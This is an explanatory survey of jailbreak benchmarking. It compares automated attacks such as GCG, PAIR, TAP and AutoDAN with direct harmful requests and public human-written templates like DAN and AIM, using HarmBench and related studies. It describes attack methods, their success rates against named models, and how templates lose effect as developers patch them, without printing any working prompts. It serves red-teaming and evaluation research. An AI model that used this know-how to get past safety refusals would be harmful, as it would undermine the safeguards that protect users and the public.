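# Direct requests and human-written jailbreaks as baselines for measuring automated attacks on language models

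## What the two baselines are and how success is counted

A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a language model to carry out a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers now write programs to find such prompts, and they usually compare a program's success rate with two simpler baselines. The first is how often the model complies when given only the harmful request. The second is how often it complies when the same request is placed inside a jailbreak prompt written by a person. Both depend on how many prompts the researchers tried, how they combined the outcomes, and who or what decided whether an answer counted as a success, so a 5% baseline may reflect quite different behaviour in two different papers.

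### Refusals and red teaming

A large language model first learns from text scraped from the internet, some of it objectionable. Developers then train it further, partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, so that it follows instructions and refuses requests it identifies as harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call this learned behaviour a refusal mechanism. Many commercial services also add filters outside the model that screen its inputs or outputs. A block by a filter is a different defence from a refusal by the model, though the user sees much the same result. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) separately counts the plain requests that a provider's interface rejected before the model wrote anything, which included most of the biological requests.

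*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) defines red teaming as taking an attacker's point of view to find a system's weaknesses. Much of the early red teaming of language models was manual. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released a dataset of 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The usual argument for automating the search for attacks is that people are slow and a model accepts any text.

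### Four ways to put a harmful request

The direct request is the harmful request with no attempt to disguise it. In HarmBench, it is the benchmark's own description of the harmful behaviour, which often makes the malicious intent plain. It should therefore be about the easiest version to refuse.

A human-written template is a fixed jailbreak prompt with a slot for any request. Its writer has usually posted it publicly. The best-known family, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), tells the model to play a character who has no rules.

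A live human red-teamer, who reads the model's answers and adjusts to them, is a much stronger opponent than a stored template. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a team member reword the requests on which their automated attack had failed against GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of the reworded requests worked.

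An automated attack hands the writing or the refining of prompts to a program. Four families recur in the comparisons:

- Token-level suffix optimisation: GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the method of Zou and colleagues, adds a string of tokens to the request and adjusts it step by step to make an affirmative answer more probable.
- Prompt refinement by an attacker model: in PAIR and TAP a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt in the light of the target's replies, with TAP exploring several branches at once.
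- Evolved templates: AutoDAN starts from jailbreak prompts that people wrote and breeds variants of them with a genetic algorithm.
- Persuasive rewording: in PAP a language model rephrases the request using strategies of persuasion.

The human and automated categories overlap. AutoDAN needs human-written templates to start from, so comparing it with the template baseline measures roughly what its evolutionary search added.

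### Attack success rate and the judge

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a harmful behaviour *y* and test prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt *i*, N is the number of prompts, and c is the judge, which returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Averaging over all the behaviours in a benchmark gives a single figure for the attack and the model.

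The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used three automatic judges in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The crudest is keyword matching, which counts any answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, even if the answer has nothing to do with the request. The second is a fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between answers, which gives each answer a risk score. The third is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to check whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The choice of judge changes the measured success rate even without an attack. For the same 50 plain requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the success rate was 30% with keyword matching, 4% with the classifier and 24% with the language model.

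Part of this is error, and part comes from different definitions of success. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the code it wrote doesn't run, because they want to measure the safeguard separately from the model's skill. A judge that scores specificity and convincingness is closer to measuring how useful the answer would be.

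### One request, ten templates

Suppose a researcher puts one harmful request into each of ten templates and sends the ten prompts to a model, and the judge finds that one of the ten answers complied. If she averages over the prompts, the ASR is 1 in 10, or 10%. If she counts the request as broken once any template works, the same answers give an ASR of 1 in 1, or 100%.

The first method is mean counting. The second is any-success counting, which for *n* requests and up to K tries at each comes to

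ASR = (1/n) · (number of requests with at least one success in K tries)

Both ways of counting can hide whether one template works on every request, as a larger example shows. Suppose we try ten requests with the same ten templates, for a hundred prompts in all. In one case, a single template works on every request and the other nine never work. In the other, a different template works on each request. Mean counting gives 10% in both cases, and any-success counting gives 100%. But the first case contains a universal jailbreak, one prompting strategy that works across the whole set, while in the second each template works on only one request. Telling the cases apart requires a table of results by template.

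Mean counting measures how well a template picked at random from the list is likely to do. Any-success counting measures whether a user who tries the templates one by one will find one that works. Both are reasonable measures, but either causes problems when a paper compares ten templates with one optimised prompt. Mean counting lowers the human-written score for every ineffective template on the list, while any-success counting gives the human-written side ten attempts and the program only one.

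Published tables mix single-try and multiple-try results. On GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, Zou and colleagues report a success rate of 29.1% for one GCG suffix and 46.9% for an "ensemble" that tried several suffixes on each request and stopped at the first success. Columns for different models in the same table also differ in the number of tries. For Google's PaLM-2, whose answers varied from run to run, they checked eight completions and counted a success if any of them complied, while they ran the GPT and Claude models on settings meant to give one fixed answer.

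The same choice applies to direct requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* uses any-success counting for its "baseline compliance rate". It runs each plain request ten times and counts the prompt as compliant if at least one answer passes three separate checks. This is meant to imitate a person who naively repeats the question. It is a good baseline, but the resulting rate will be equal to or higher than the average for a single try.

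### What the direct request controls for

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a jailbreak as a transformation of a prompt, with the direct request as the special case that leaves the prompt unchanged. The direct request serves as a control, like the untreated group in a medical trial. Some models answer some harmful requests without any persuasion, and a paper that omits the control attributes that compliance to the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives this as the reason for reading attack success rate (ASR) together with a "baseline unsafe-response rate", the share of unmodified prompts that draw a violating answer.

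The simplest correction is a subtraction. The gain over the direct request is the attack's ASR minus the direct request's ASR, on the same model, with the same requests and the same judge. Zou and colleagues tested 388 harmful behaviours. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of them when asked plainly and with 29.1% when a single GCG suffix followed the request:

29.1 − 8.0 = 21.1 percentage points

The success rate without the attack was already more than a quarter of the raw figure. The 21.1-point increase is a net change, because a suffix can also stop the model from answering requests it would otherwise have answered. When the same team joined three suffixes into one long string, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification, and the ASR fell to 24.2%.

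Subtracting the plain request's success rate from the ensemble's 46.9% is not as clean a comparison, because the ensemble had several tries at each request and the plain request had only one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend matched response budgets, which here would mean giving the plain request as many tries as the attack. But GPT-4 was on settings meant to return one fixed answer, so repeating the request would have added little. A fair control would also have needed some randomness in the model's output.

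Subtracting the direct-request success rate can change which model looks weaker. Under the language-model judge in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, GCG reached 34% on Vicuna-7B and 18% on Meta's Llama 2-7B, which makes Vicuna look like the easier target. But Vicuna complied with 24% of the plain requests and Llama 2 with none, so the gains are 10 and 18 points. With 50 requests, that is five extra successes against nine, and Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance for their differences. The gain can also be negative, as when translation into low-resource languages scored 6% on Vicuna, 18 points below the plain requests.

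Direct requests also show which questions the model will answer without a jailbreak. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) reports tests of GPT-4 on 40 questions from eight categories that OpenAI's usage policy disallowed, asked both plainly and inside 78 templates collected from the public. Plain questions drew prohibited content 29.0% of the time and templates 74.6%, a gain of 45.6 points. In two of the categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, GPT-4 answered every question every time with or without a template, so the gain was zero. Without those two categories, the paper's counts give 5.3% for plain questions and 66.1% for templates, a gain of about 61 points. Including requests that the model never refused had therefore raised both success rates and reduced the difference between them.

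### What the template stands for

The human-written template shows what an attacker can achieve with little effort. A person who copies one from a website needs no access to the model's weights, no computing budget and no understanding of why the prompt works. GCG needs access to the internals of a model to optimise against, either the target or a substitute whose suffixes also work on the target. Mazeika and colleagues report that generating a single test case against a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. If the copied template works as well, GCG adds little to what an unskilled user could already do.

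An attack that beats the direct request has some effect. If it beats the human-written templates, that is evidence that it works better than existing jailbreaks, provided the researchers chose effective templates. Neither comparison is much evidence of how the attack compares with a skilled person who adapts to the model, because a stored template cannot respond to a refusal.

### Where the practice came from

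Researchers were comparing machine-written tests with human-written ones before the jailbreak literature began. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. For comparison, they also ran 2,598 opening questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. One version of the question-writing model, trained by reinforcement learning, produced questions roughly as difficult and varied as the human ones. A more aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but its questions were repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible".

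Perez and colleagues were measuring offensive replies, and many of the questions that drew them were innocent. Since there was no harmful request behind each question, they had nothing to send plainly as a control. Researchers added that baseline when they began measuring whether models comply with harmful requests. Zou and colleagues included a "prompt only" condition in July 2023, querying each model with no attempt to attack it. *Jailbroken* (2023), which they cite, already had a control that repeats each of 32 harmful prompts verbatim. GPT-4 complied with one of them (3%) and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with none; the paper treats these low rates as confirmation that the models should refuse the prompts. The plain-question test in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, a paper first posted in May 2023, may be older still.

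Zou and colleagues also tested a small version of the human baseline, a one-line instruction taken from earlier manual jailbreaks that tells the model how to begin its answer. It raised GPT-4's compliance from 8.0% to 13.1%. Mazeika and colleagues later included both baselines alongside automated attacks in one benchmark, calling the plain request Direct Request and a collection of full public templates Human Jailbreaks.

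## The HarmBench benchmark: fourteen automated attacks against the two baselines

Papers on automated attacks multiplied in 2023, but their results were hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found that ten earlier papers used at least nine evaluation setups, which differed in their requests and judges. Two of the ten had tested jailbreak templates from the public, but neither ran an automated attack alongside them. In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench, in which they used one procedure to test 14 automated attacks and the two baselines on 29 text models. The 14 attacks come from 11 methods, since GCG appears in three versions and TAP in two.

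Every model in HarmBench is now old, so the scores are a poor guide to how robust current models are. They are still good for comparing the baselines with the automated attacks, because the plain requests, the templates and the attacks were all tested on the same models and scored by the same judges.

### The requests

HarmBench has 400 text requests, plus 110 that come with an image. Half of the text requests are "standard" ones, which are single self-contained sentences modelled on earlier datasets. Another 100 are "contextual" and come with a background passage. In one, the passage is a profile of a voter, and the request is for an email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes. The remaining 100 are for the text of copyrighted books or songs.

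The team had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, which they used as a guide to write requests by hand that would break laws or widely held norms. They then made several passes to remove or change requests that people might well make for innocent reasons. They give writing encryption code as one example of a bad test, because developers of security software need it as well as the makers of ransomware. This filtering matters a lot for the direct request, since it is hard to call an answer a failure if most people asking had a good reason.

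HarmBench includes contextual requests partly because the answers to some harmful requests are easy to find without a language model. One of its authors spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen requests from each of three datasets. The author found answers to 50% of the requests from AdvBench, the dataset of Zou and colleagues, 55% of those from another earlier dataset, and none of HarmBench's contextual requests.

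### From request to score

Besides sending each request plainly, the team put it into a fixed set of public templates similar to DAN. The human-written score is the mean over the resulting prompts. Judging by the published scores, the team seems to have used about five templates per request. On the 100 copyright requests, the human-written score is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points for 28 of the 29 models, as it would be with 500 prompts.

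Each model then writes up to 512 tokens using greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. Fixing the answer length also matters, because Mazeika and colleagues found that varying it alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had used keyword matching on answers of varying lengths.

The judge for standard and contextual requests is a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B that the team trained over 15 rounds to imitate GPT-4's verdicts. In each round, GPT-4 classified roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers, and the team added those that the current judge classified differently to the training set for the next version. The finished judge agreed with human labels on 93.2% of about 600 answers, compared with 88.4% for an earlier judge built on GPT-4 and 69.9% for keyword matching.

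The labellers and the judge used the same written criteria. An answer counts as a success even if it includes warnings, but not if it is vague, very short, or discusses the request without carrying it out. The rule against only discussing the request probably affects the templates more than the plain requests, since a model can play the character a template describes without supplying anything harmful.

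The judge disagrees with people on roughly one answer in 15, which is good by the standards of the field but makes the smallest scores less reliable. Although the errors are probably rarer on outright refusals, a gap of a point or less between the two baselines means little.

Copyright requests have a separate judge, which compares chunks of the answer with chunks of the original work and counts only close reproduction of the text. If the model tries to comply but fails to reproduce the text, the answer therefore doesn't count, although a failed attempt would count for the other requests.

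### Scores on the standard requests

The table gives success rates in percent on the 200 standard requests for six of the 29 models. GCG has no score on the closed models because it needs access to a model's internals. TAP-Transfer takes prompts that TAP found while attacking GPT-4 and reuses them on every model.

| Model | GCG | TAP-Transfer | Human-written templates | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
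| Llama 2 7B | 34.5 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 90.5 | 88.4 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 66.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | – | 60.3 | 2.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | – | 81.9 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude 2 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zephyr's developers tuned it to be helpful but did not train it to avoid harmful outputs, and it complied with 83% of the plain requests. An attack could therefore add at most 17 points, and GCG added 7.5. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B was far lower, at 34.5%, but that model complied with none of the plain requests, so GCG added all 34.5 points, more than four times its gain on Zephyr.

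The direct-request rate seems to depend mainly on how developers trained a model to refuse. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 using a pool of attacks that GCG kept updating during training. R2D2 and Zephyr both started from Mistral 7B, yet R2D2 complied with 1% of the direct requests.

R2D2 also shows how misleading a narrow set of tests can be. PAIR succeeded on 57.5% of the requests and TAP on 76.5%, but the model would have seemed close to unbreakable if tested only with GCG and the two baselines. Mazeika and colleagues note that the training helped least against attacks that didn't resemble the one used in training.

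### When an attack does worse than no attack

GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 complied with 35.0% of the plain requests but only 2.7% of the template prompts, which is the oddest result in the table. The previous version, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613, had complied with 16.5% of the plain requests and 25.9% of the template prompts. Most likely the newer model had learned to refuse the templates themselves.

Averaging over the templates could understate how many requests someone would succeed on by trying all five. Five templates and 200 requests make 1,000 prompts, so 2.7% is 27 successes. If each success was on a different request, trying every template would have worked on 27 of the 200 requests, or 13.5%, which is still far below 35%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the same calculation gives at most 7.5%, compared with 7.0% for direct requests.

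Templates scored below the direct request on six of the 29 models, five of them closed. The difference was under half a percentage point on Claude 1 and Gemini Pro. The drops were larger on GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106, both versions of GPT-4, and Koala 7B, an open model that complied with 49.5% of the direct requests and 31.6% of the template prompts. Koala's developers had included adversarial prompts in its training data, but this may not explain the drop, because the larger Koala 13B had the same kind of training and complied with the templates more often than with the direct requests, by ten percentage points.

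Several automated attacks also scored lower than the direct request on some models. PAP averaged 13.9% across the 29 models, against 23.9% for the direct request, and it scored lower than the direct request on 16 of them. On Zephyr it cut compliance from 83.0% to 31.1%, possibly because a persuasive rewrite changes the request, so a model that would have complied answers a milder question and the judge marks the answer as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues could not test PAP in its full form because the rewriting model its inventors had trained was not public. They used a version that relies on examples in the prompt, and to save money they replaced the closed models in several attacks with the open model Mixtral 8x7B.

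Three of the suffix optimisers, PEZ, GBDA and UAT, did little better. They are older methods of the same kind as GCG, and the team ran each of them on 19 open models. PEZ and UAT failed to beat the direct request on 12 of the 19 and GBDA failed on 11, counting ties at zero on the Llama 2 models. On one open model, Starling 7B, PEZ succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the direct request. Without that control, PEZ's result would look impressive.

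The Zero-Shot attack, which comes from Perez and colleagues, uses a language model to write test prompts without optimising them against the target. It also barely differed from its control, averaging 25.4%, 1.5 percentage points above the direct request.

### The printed averages compare different sets of models

The bottom row of HarmBench's results lists each attack's average success rate. On standard requests, the average is 69.1% for GCG, 31.9% for the templates and 23.9% for the direct request. GCG's average is about 37 points higher than the templates'.

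But the averages for the templates and the direct request cover all 29 models, while GCG's covers only 19 open ones. GCG could not run on the eight closed models and has no score for Qwen 72B or Mixtral 8x7B. Most of the closed models rarely complied with anything, so they lower the two baselines' averages but not GCG's.

The scores for individual models make it possible to redo the comparison on the 19 models that all three share. The following is arithmetic from the published scores:

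GCG: 1,313.5 / 19 = 69.1

Templates: 775.6 / 19 = 40.8

Direct request: 562.0 / 19 = 29.6

| Models | GCG | Human-written templates | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed (19 for GCG, 29 for the baselines) | 69.1 | 31.9 | 23.9 |
| The same 19 open models (arithmetic) | 69.1 | 40.8 | 29.6 |
| The eight closed models (arithmetic) | – | 5.8 | 10.2 |

GCG's lead over the templates falls from 37 points to 28, and its gain over the direct request falls from 45 points to about 40. The correction matters more for the weak attacks. PEZ averages 32.2%, which is eight points above the printed direct-request average but less than three points above the direct-request average on the same 19 models.

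Comparing the attacks on the same models also changes the ranking of the strongest ones. TAP-Transfer's reported average is 60.0%, nine points below GCG's, but that average includes the closed models. On GCG's 19 models, TAP-Transfer averages 66.7%, and AutoDAN, which ran on 21 open models, averages 69.2%. So three quite different attacks are within about two and a half points of one another, and TAP-Transfer needs no access to the target's internals.

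The split between open and closed models also explains why the templates' reported average gain over the direct request is only eight points. The templates gain 11 points on the 19 open models but lose more than four on the eight closed models of late 2023. Most of that loss comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106. On the other seven closed models, the templates average 6.3% and the direct request 6.6%, which is no real difference.

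### Requests with context, and copyrighted text

When asked directly, models complied with an average of 46.2% of contextual requests, nearly double the rate for standard ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 complied with 10% of standard requests and 52% of contextual ones. Even Llama 2 13B, which almost never complied with standard requests, complied with 9% of contextual ones.

Mazeika and colleagues call the pattern concerning because a search engine can't substitute for a model on these requests. The cause is unclear from the scores. The request may sound less alarming when the incriminating detail is in the background passage, or developers may have trained their models mostly on short harmful questions.

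The templates averaged 41.4% on contextual requests, almost five points below direct requests. The closed models again account for most of the difference. Averages calculated from the individual scores are 52% for templates and 53% for direct requests on the 21 open models, compared with 14% and 28% on the eight closed models. The average for the human-written baseline therefore depends on the mix of requests as well as the mix of models.

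On the copyright tests, neither GCG, the strongest suffix attack, nor the human-written templates did better on average than directly requesting the text. GCG averaged 4.6% on the 19 models it was tested on, against 5.3% for the direct request on the same models. Across all 29 models, the templates averaged 4.3% and the direct request 7.3%. These averages are recomputed from the individual scores because the printed ones are wrong. GCG's is printed as 50.7%, although its highest score on any single model is 10.0%.

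A model can reproduce a song's lyrics only if it has memorised them, and a jailbreak can't supply them. Mazeika and colleagues found higher copyright scores among the largest models and suspect that the smaller ones couldn't do the task. A low copyright score can therefore mean either that the model refused or that it didn't know the text.

Across all 400 text requests, the human-written templates have a success rate only about two percentage points higher than that of the direct request, 27.3% against 25.3% (the second figure is calculated).

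### Limits of the comparison

Averaging the templates' success rates puts them at a disadvantage, because PAIR and TAP try many prompts before they submit one for scoring. With five templates, the share of requests that at least one of them breaks could be anywhere from the mean to five times the mean, capped at 100%. On Llama 2 7B this hardly matters, since the mean is 0.1% and the share is at most 0.5%. On Vicuna 7B, where the templates averaged 47.5%, the share could be anywhere from 47.5% to 100%, so the averages alone can't show whether GCG's 90.0% on that model beats a person who tries all five templates.

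AutoDAN, which starts from human-written prompts, had an average attack success rate of 68.3% on the 21 open models, compared with 41.8% for the templates. If its starting prompts were about as good as those templates, its search added roughly 26 percentage points. But on the three Llama 2 models, where the templates almost never worked, AutoDAN succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time, while GCG succeeded 28% to 36% of the time. Generating variants of a prompt seems to help only if the original prompt has some effect.

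The strength of an automated attack also depends on the models that assist it. TAP scored 41.7% on GPT-4 Turbo when it attacked that model directly with Mixtral's help. TAP-Transfer, which reused prompts from a run with GPT-4 as both target and judge, scored 81.9%. The reused prompts probably did better because GPT-4 is a better judge and is closely related to GPT-4 Turbo. That close relation also makes the 81.9% a weaker test of transfer to an unfamiliar model than the name "TAP-Transfer" suggests.

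Claude and Gemini were behind filters that outside researchers could not switch off. Both baselines had a success rate of zero against Claude 2, and no attack succeeded on more than 2.0% of standard requests. This is evidence that Anthropic's service as a whole was hard to attack with these methods, but it doesn't show how much of that resistance came from the model. Claude 2 is therefore hard to compare with GPT-4, since OpenAI's interface had no such filter as far as the team knew.

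Greedy decoding makes the benchmark repeatable, but real users often get somewhat random answers and can ask again. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable token. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested direct requests under 50 different sampling settings and counted a request as successful if it worked under any of them. Vicuna's success rate rose from 52% to 95%, and Llama 2's from 31% to 72%. HarmBench's direct-request scores therefore probably understate what a user who kept asking could have got from the same models.

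The models date from February 2024 or earlier, so their template scores can't be used as expected scores for newer models. They are still useful for spotting a baseline that behaved strangely, as on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### What later studies kept

HarmBench's requests are more widely used than its full design, and later studies often use only some of them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a paper on jailbreaks written by ordinary users, gives its main results on the 159 standard requests in HarmBench's test set. These results exclude the contextual requests, on which asking directly succeeds most often. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tests human red-teamers and six automated attacks against defended models on 240 of the requests.

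The 200 standard requests were still in use in October 2026, when *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested a panel of leading models on them and on 173,743 translated variants in 60 languages. Some variants were paraphrases, and paraphrasing did not raise the success rate. The paper attributes this to each HarmBench request being one direct sentence, which a paraphrase mostly repeats. This is mildly reassuring for the direct-request baseline, because it suggests that the score doesn't depend on the exact wording Mazeika and colleagues chose.

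Later benchmarks kept the two baselines, though sometimes under other names. Nguyen and colleagues still include the unmodified request and use Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B as two of their three targets. Chu and colleagues include both, with the direct question as their baseline and three human-written templates among their 17 attacks. They chose the three templates with the most votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks. They tested nine models on 160 questions, ten from each of 16 categories, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers.

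Results reported separately for each template show variation that is lost in HarmBench's averages. On GPT-4, one template succeeded on 62% of the questions and another on 8%, compared with 38% for the plain questions. Whether human-written jailbreaks beat the direct request on that model therefore depends on the template.

The choice of template no longer mattered on Meta's newer models. All three templates succeeded between 0% and 2% of the time on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, compared with 39% for the plain questions. The 39% is high partly because the set includes questions that most models will answer. Across the nine models, plain questions succeeded 94% of the time in the category on disclosing the use of AI and 3% of the time in the category on illegal activities. The easy questions also make the effect of the templates easier to see, because Llama 3.1 answered every plain question about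 adult content but none of them inside any of the templates. Chu and colleagues conclude that such models' refusals depend on the jailbreak text as well as the question, in which case a famous template would make a refusal more likely.

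## Jailbreak prompts collected from the public, and how they age

The score of a human-written baseline depends on which templates the researchers collected and when. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected far more templates than HarmBench used and tested the same set on three successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The average template succeeded 68.5% of the time on the first version and 10.3% on the third, while compliance with the questions asked without a template hardly changed.

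### Collecting 1,405 templates

Shen and colleagues searched 14 places where people shared prompts for chatbots: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Between December 2022 and December 2023, they collected 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks. They identified the jailbreaks mostly by the labels users had given their own posts.

Many of the jailbreaks were near-copies. The team compared the text of every pair, linked the similar ones and ran a clustering algorithm, which produced 131 groups. Only 11 had nine or more members. The group around the original DAN prompt was among the earliest and spread the most widely.

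The main test used five templates from each of the 11 large groups: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two chosen at random. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each of 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy disallowed. Each of the 390 questions went into each of the 55 templates five times, for 107,250 prompts per model.

The judge was ChatGLM, an open model and one of the six targets. It agreed with human labels on about 90% of 400 answers. Its published error rates imply that it counted as successes roughly one in seven of the answers that people had marked as failures, so the lowest scores in the study may be too high.

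### The average template and the best one

For each model, Shen and colleagues report the success rate of the plain questions, the mean success rate over the 55 templates, and the success rate of the most effective template. Unlike counting a question as a success whenever any template works, the third measure shows whether one template is a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Direct request (%) | Average template (%) | Best template (%) |
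|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 | 44.2 | 68.5 | 99.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 91.0 |
| ChatGLM | 59.7 | 68.1 | 97.3 |
| Dolly | 85.7 | 87.0 | 93.9 |
| Vicuna | 47.7 | 65.6 | 95.0 |

On PaLM 2, the average template raised the success rate by less than three points over the plain question, but the best one succeeded 91% of the time, so the average understates how much a template can help an attacker.

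Easy questions, here on legal, financial and health advice, raise the direct-request scores and shrink the gain from using a template, as they do in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. In six categories with more obvious harm (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations), GPT-3.5 complied with about 9% of the plain questions and 60% of the template prompts, a gain of 51 points, compared with 27.5 over all 13 categories.

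Some templates fit the question poorly. In the political lobbying category, GPT-3.5 complied with 96.7% of the plain questions but only 89.6% of the template prompts. One template cast the model as a character with a sexual purpose, and the model refused to write campaign emails because they were unrelated to that purpose.

Popularity was a weak predictor of effectiveness. Of the 55 templates from the large groups, 15 succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, as did 16 of the 129 templates sampled from the smaller groups.

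Five templates scored above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. This doesn't show that the template worked throughout that time, because the scores come from fixed versions of the models released in March 2023.

### The same templates on three versions of GPT-3.5

To see whether the templates lasted, the team repeated the test on GPT-3.5 versions from June and November 2023.

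| GPT-3.5 version | Direct request (%) | Average of 55 templates (%) | Best of the 55 (%) | Average of the 129 less common templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 |

This is the clearest evidence of ageing, since only the model changed between the rows. The flat direct-request score shows that OpenAI had not made the model more cautious about these subjects in general. HarmBench used different requests and a different judge, and its scores for human-written jailbreaks fell just as sharply between the June and November versions.

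Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into the templates that had stopped working. The November model refused those too, so it was reacting to the template rather than the question. They infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Their test doesn't show whether the safeguard was a change in the model's training or a filter placed in front of it.

The safeguard was fairly brittle. Rewording the templates by machine raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best rate to as much as 85.7%. These gains are somewhat inflated because the team tried several rewordings of each template. Three of the 129 less common templates worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

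Calling the list "old" is also imprecise, because by the paper's dates, users posted at least five of the 55 templates after the November version came out. None of those five did better than 47.7% either, perhaps because they resembled earlier templates.

### Public templates on GPT-4 and Claude

*Jailbroken* reports a smaller test of the same kind on models from two companies. It used four templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on whether a jailbreak worked. Two had the most votes in April 2023, and two had the highest scores on the site's own rating. On GPT-4, the four templates succeeded on 75%, 53%, 50% and 0% of 32 harmful requests, an average of about 45%. On Claude v1.3, three never worked and the fourth succeeded on 9% of the requests.

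Claude was not much harder to jailbreak by other means. The researchers also built attacks by hand, combining several simple tricks in one prompt, and the best succeeded against Claude on 84% of the requests. The difference persisted on a second set of 317 requests, where the most popular template, AIM, succeeded on 86% with GPT-4 and none with Claude, while two of the hand-built combinations succeeded on 87% and 89% with Claude.

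Claude also refused a harmless control question when it was placed inside a role-play template, as GPT-3.5 later did. *Jailbroken* cites evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and concludes that such targeted training is not enough. If a table had included only the four templates as its human-written jailbreaks, Claude would have looked nearly impossible to jailbreak.

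*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) used AIM as its only human-written template. It tested AIM on 100 requests alongside PAIR, GCG and an attack that starts from a fixed prompt and improves a suffix by random search.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) | GPT-3.5, November 2023 (%) | GPT-4, January 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM template | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 69 | 0 | 71 | 34 |
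| GCG | 80 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Random search | 89 | 90 | 93 | 78 |

Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched AIM because it was so popular. They can't show this with their own data, since they tested only one version of each model. But *Jailbroken* had measured a 97% success rate for AIM on an earlier GPT-3.5 and 75% on an earlier GPT-4. The two papers used different requests and judges, which could explain some of the change, but hardly a drop from 97% to zero.

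Llama 2 is Meta's model, so OpenAI's patching can't explain the zero success rate on it. Llama 2 was very cautious in general and refused more than 60% of 100 harmless questions on the same topics. The comparison also didn't include direct requests, so it's unclear how much of the 90% success rate on Vicuna was due to the template.

The strongest row also relied on human work, because the random search started from a fixed prompt that its inventors had refined by hand. The gap between 0% and 78% on GPT-4 is therefore partly due to comparing an old public prompt with a newer one written by specialists.

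### Why a fixed template weakens

Developers can also read the forums where jailbreak templates are posted. They can then add examples of a template to the training data, paired with refusals, or train a filter to recognise it. The template's wording stays the same whatever the request, and it is usually long (the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens), so a model can learn to refuse the wording without getting better at judging the request.

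The wording also changes slowly enough that a filter trained on old jailbreaks still catches most new ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) sorted jailbreaks from 2023 by date and trained a detector on the first month. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, as newer templates drifted away from the old ones. It was a separate classifier, so the result shows how recognisable public templates are, not how often a chatbot refuses them.

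*WildTeaming at Scale* comes closer to testing the effect of training by training versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different data and measuring three success rates. One version had no refusals in its training data. Another added public safety data, including DAN-style templates. A third instead added WildJailbreak, a large set of new jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless lookalikes that the researchers generated.

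| Added safety data | DAN-style templates (%) | Newly generated jailbreaks (%) | Direct request (%) |
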